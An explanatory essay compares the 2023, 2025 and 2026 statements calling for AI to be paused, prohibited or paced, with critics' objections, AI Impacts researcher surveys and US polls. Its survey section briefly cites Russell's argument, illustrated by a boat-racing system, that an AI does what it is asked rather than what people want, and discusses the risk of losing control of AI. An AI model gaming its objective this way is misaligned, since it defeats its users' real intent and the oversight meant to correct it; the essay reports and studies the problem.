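The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July 2026 and later had 1,386 signatures. The signers wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, which might include ways to check that a rival's data centre is keeping to an agreed limit. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic had asked for a similar option in June.

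| Statement | What the signers want | Condition for continuing | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Audited safety rules that make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" | Developers, who must show that their systems are safe |
| October 2025 | A prohibition on superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Anyone who wants to build it |
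| July 2026 | Tools for slowing automated AI development | None | Anyone who wants to slow down, once the tools exist |

The 2025 statement would stop development unless people agree that it is safe, while the 2026 statement would let it continue unless people have the tools to slow it and agree to use them. This change helps to explain why Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the 2026 statement, which required nothing of their companies.

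The employees' request may still be more practical. In 2023, FLI wanted a verifiable pause, but rival companies and countries had no tested way to verify one. A prohibition on superintelligence would need the same verification tools. One signer, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

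Rodriguez describes an option between the two. Companies would keep developing a model until it became dangerously good at something, such as hacking, and would then have to prove they could control it before making it more capable. She compares this to requiring a builder to show that a skyscraper is sound before adding more floors. A company that could prove this immediately would lose hardly any time. But she thinks current safety tests are too poor to prove it, and by the time a model reaches that point, it already exists and thieves could steal it.

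### Why some people refused to sign

Yudkowsky declined to sign the 2023 letter because it asked for too little, and called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. LeCun declined because he disagreed with its premise. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities (2026)* cites a post from that month in which he called the scale of the alignment problem "ridiculously overblown" and said people widely underestimated their ability to solve it. Amodei later objected that the models of 2023 were too weak for a pause to be useful.

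Researchers whose work the letter cites also criticized it. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, who had written about the dangers of large language models, objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected people whom AI was already harming. FLI replied that it cared about both kinds of harm. This answers the charge of indifference, but a pause in training larger models would not have affected the systems already in use.

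Others feared that rivals would catch up, but FLI answered that six months was too short for that. This answer would be harder to defend today, because Amodei estimates that America's lead over China is rarely more than six to 12 months, and a complete six-month stop would usually use up at least half of that lead.

Some critics reject the danger that all these statements take for granted. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that predictions of extinction are not specific enough to test. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily produce a working plague, since one wrong step would ruin the result. Neither side can prove its case at present, so whichever side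 bears the burden of proof loses the argument. Khlaaf would place that burden on those who warn of disaster, while FLI places it on those who build AI.

The prohibition proposed in the 2025 statement might never end, because scientists may be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe without studying systems close to it. A supporter could answer that the prohibition should last as long as nobody understands the danger.

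Some doubt whether anyone would use the tools in the 2026 approach. FLI had cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA experiments, as a precedent for restraint. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* accepts that Asilomar did much good, but argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves as scientific rivals can. Its example is Boeing, which was under pressure to catch up with Airbus and hid the limitations of the 737 Max. Ilya Sutskever signed the employees' statement but warned that pacing would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

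### What AI researchers want

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round. In 2023 the project asked some respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, and *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the 675 answers.

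| Preferred rate of progress, 2023 | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

38.4% preferred faster progress and 34.7% slower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so fear of a rival does not explain why so many preferred faster progress. For the same reason, someone who chose "slower" might still oppose a pause by a single company or country.

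Many of those researchers were still worried. AI Impacts gave them a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for and not what they want, as the boat-racing system did. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that only 33% thought it was harder in 2016. Part of the rise may come from the sample, because AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two conferences in the earlier rounds and in six venues in 2023. The question also measures only relative difficulty, so a researcher who answers "much harder" may expect a solution in ten years or never.

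Researchers can believe the problem is serious and still want AI to advance quickly if they expect it to do more good than harm. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of respondents in the 2023 round of the survey thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that 68% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

AI Impacts conducted its latest survey of researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, so the answers predate that year's attacks by AI agents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%. Researchers also expected less time to prepare, as their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people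 moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest.

These estimates depend heavily on the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, the date was 2098. In 2023 one group's median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster from AI in general was 5%. Another group's median estimate of the chance of such a disaster through people's inability to control AI was 10%, though it should have been lower, because loss of control is only one way for AI to cause a disaster. In a separate study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates who first saw the odds of some rare events gave estimates of the risk from AI that were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

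### Who answers and who signs

AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to the latest survey, but only 10% replied. If people with one opinion are more likely to reply, the survey will overstate how common that opinion is. For example, if 26% of all researchers wanted slower progress and they were one and a half times as likely to reply as everyone else, about 35% of the replies would express that view.

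AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the project tries to prevent bias in who replies. Its invitations mention the future of AI progress but not its risks, and it pays people to take part. In 2023, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result, but it does not rule out other differences between people who reply and people who don't. A critic in a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* proposed inviting only about 4,000 people and paying each of them more.

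AI Impacts' sample probably under-represents staff at frontier companies, because it is drawn from conferences where those companies now publish less. Nobody appears to have published a poll of a representative sample of these staff. The 1,386 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* cannot replace such a poll, since employees who disagreed had nothing to sign, but they do show that concern about the pace extends to the people who run the research.

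More recent surveys of researchers are much smaller. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll by the publication Cybernews of 103 researchers who had written AI papers, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Even if the sample was random, a poll this small has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. This may be the same poll, with those who wanted to stop development added to those who wanted to slow it.

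In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% of respondents also said recursive self-improvement already exists. The definition covered an AI that helps create a better version of itself, with less human involvement afterwards, so some of these respondents may have been thinking of today's coding agents.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Rodriguez says that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. Other polls cover the danger of AI or particular policies. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for people to control.

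In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The answers are compatible, because someone can find today's chatbots helpful and still oppose building far more capable systems.

FLI released its own national poll with the 2025 statement. In the poll, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. FLI's president, Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, which would include people who were unsure. A comment under *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) describes the same 64% as wanting to wait "until it is proven", which is a stricter condition than scientific agreement.

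In an AI Policy Institute poll reported by NDTV, 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow it down. This figure combines two policies, and many people who want rules may not want delay. Asked whether American companies should pace development even if China did not agree to, 65% said yes. That is a clearer sign of support for slowing down, because the question included a possible drawback. Like FLI, the AI Policy Institute favours stricter policy, so a poll by an organisation without a position would be a useful check.

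FLI's 2025 statement sets two conditions, scientific consensus and public support. Both are matters of opinion, so polls could show whether developers had met them. Researchers currently disagree even about whether slower progress would be better, and most Americans in FLI's poll want scientists to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. Even if scientists agreed, they could still be wrong, as nineteenth-century physicists were about the aether.
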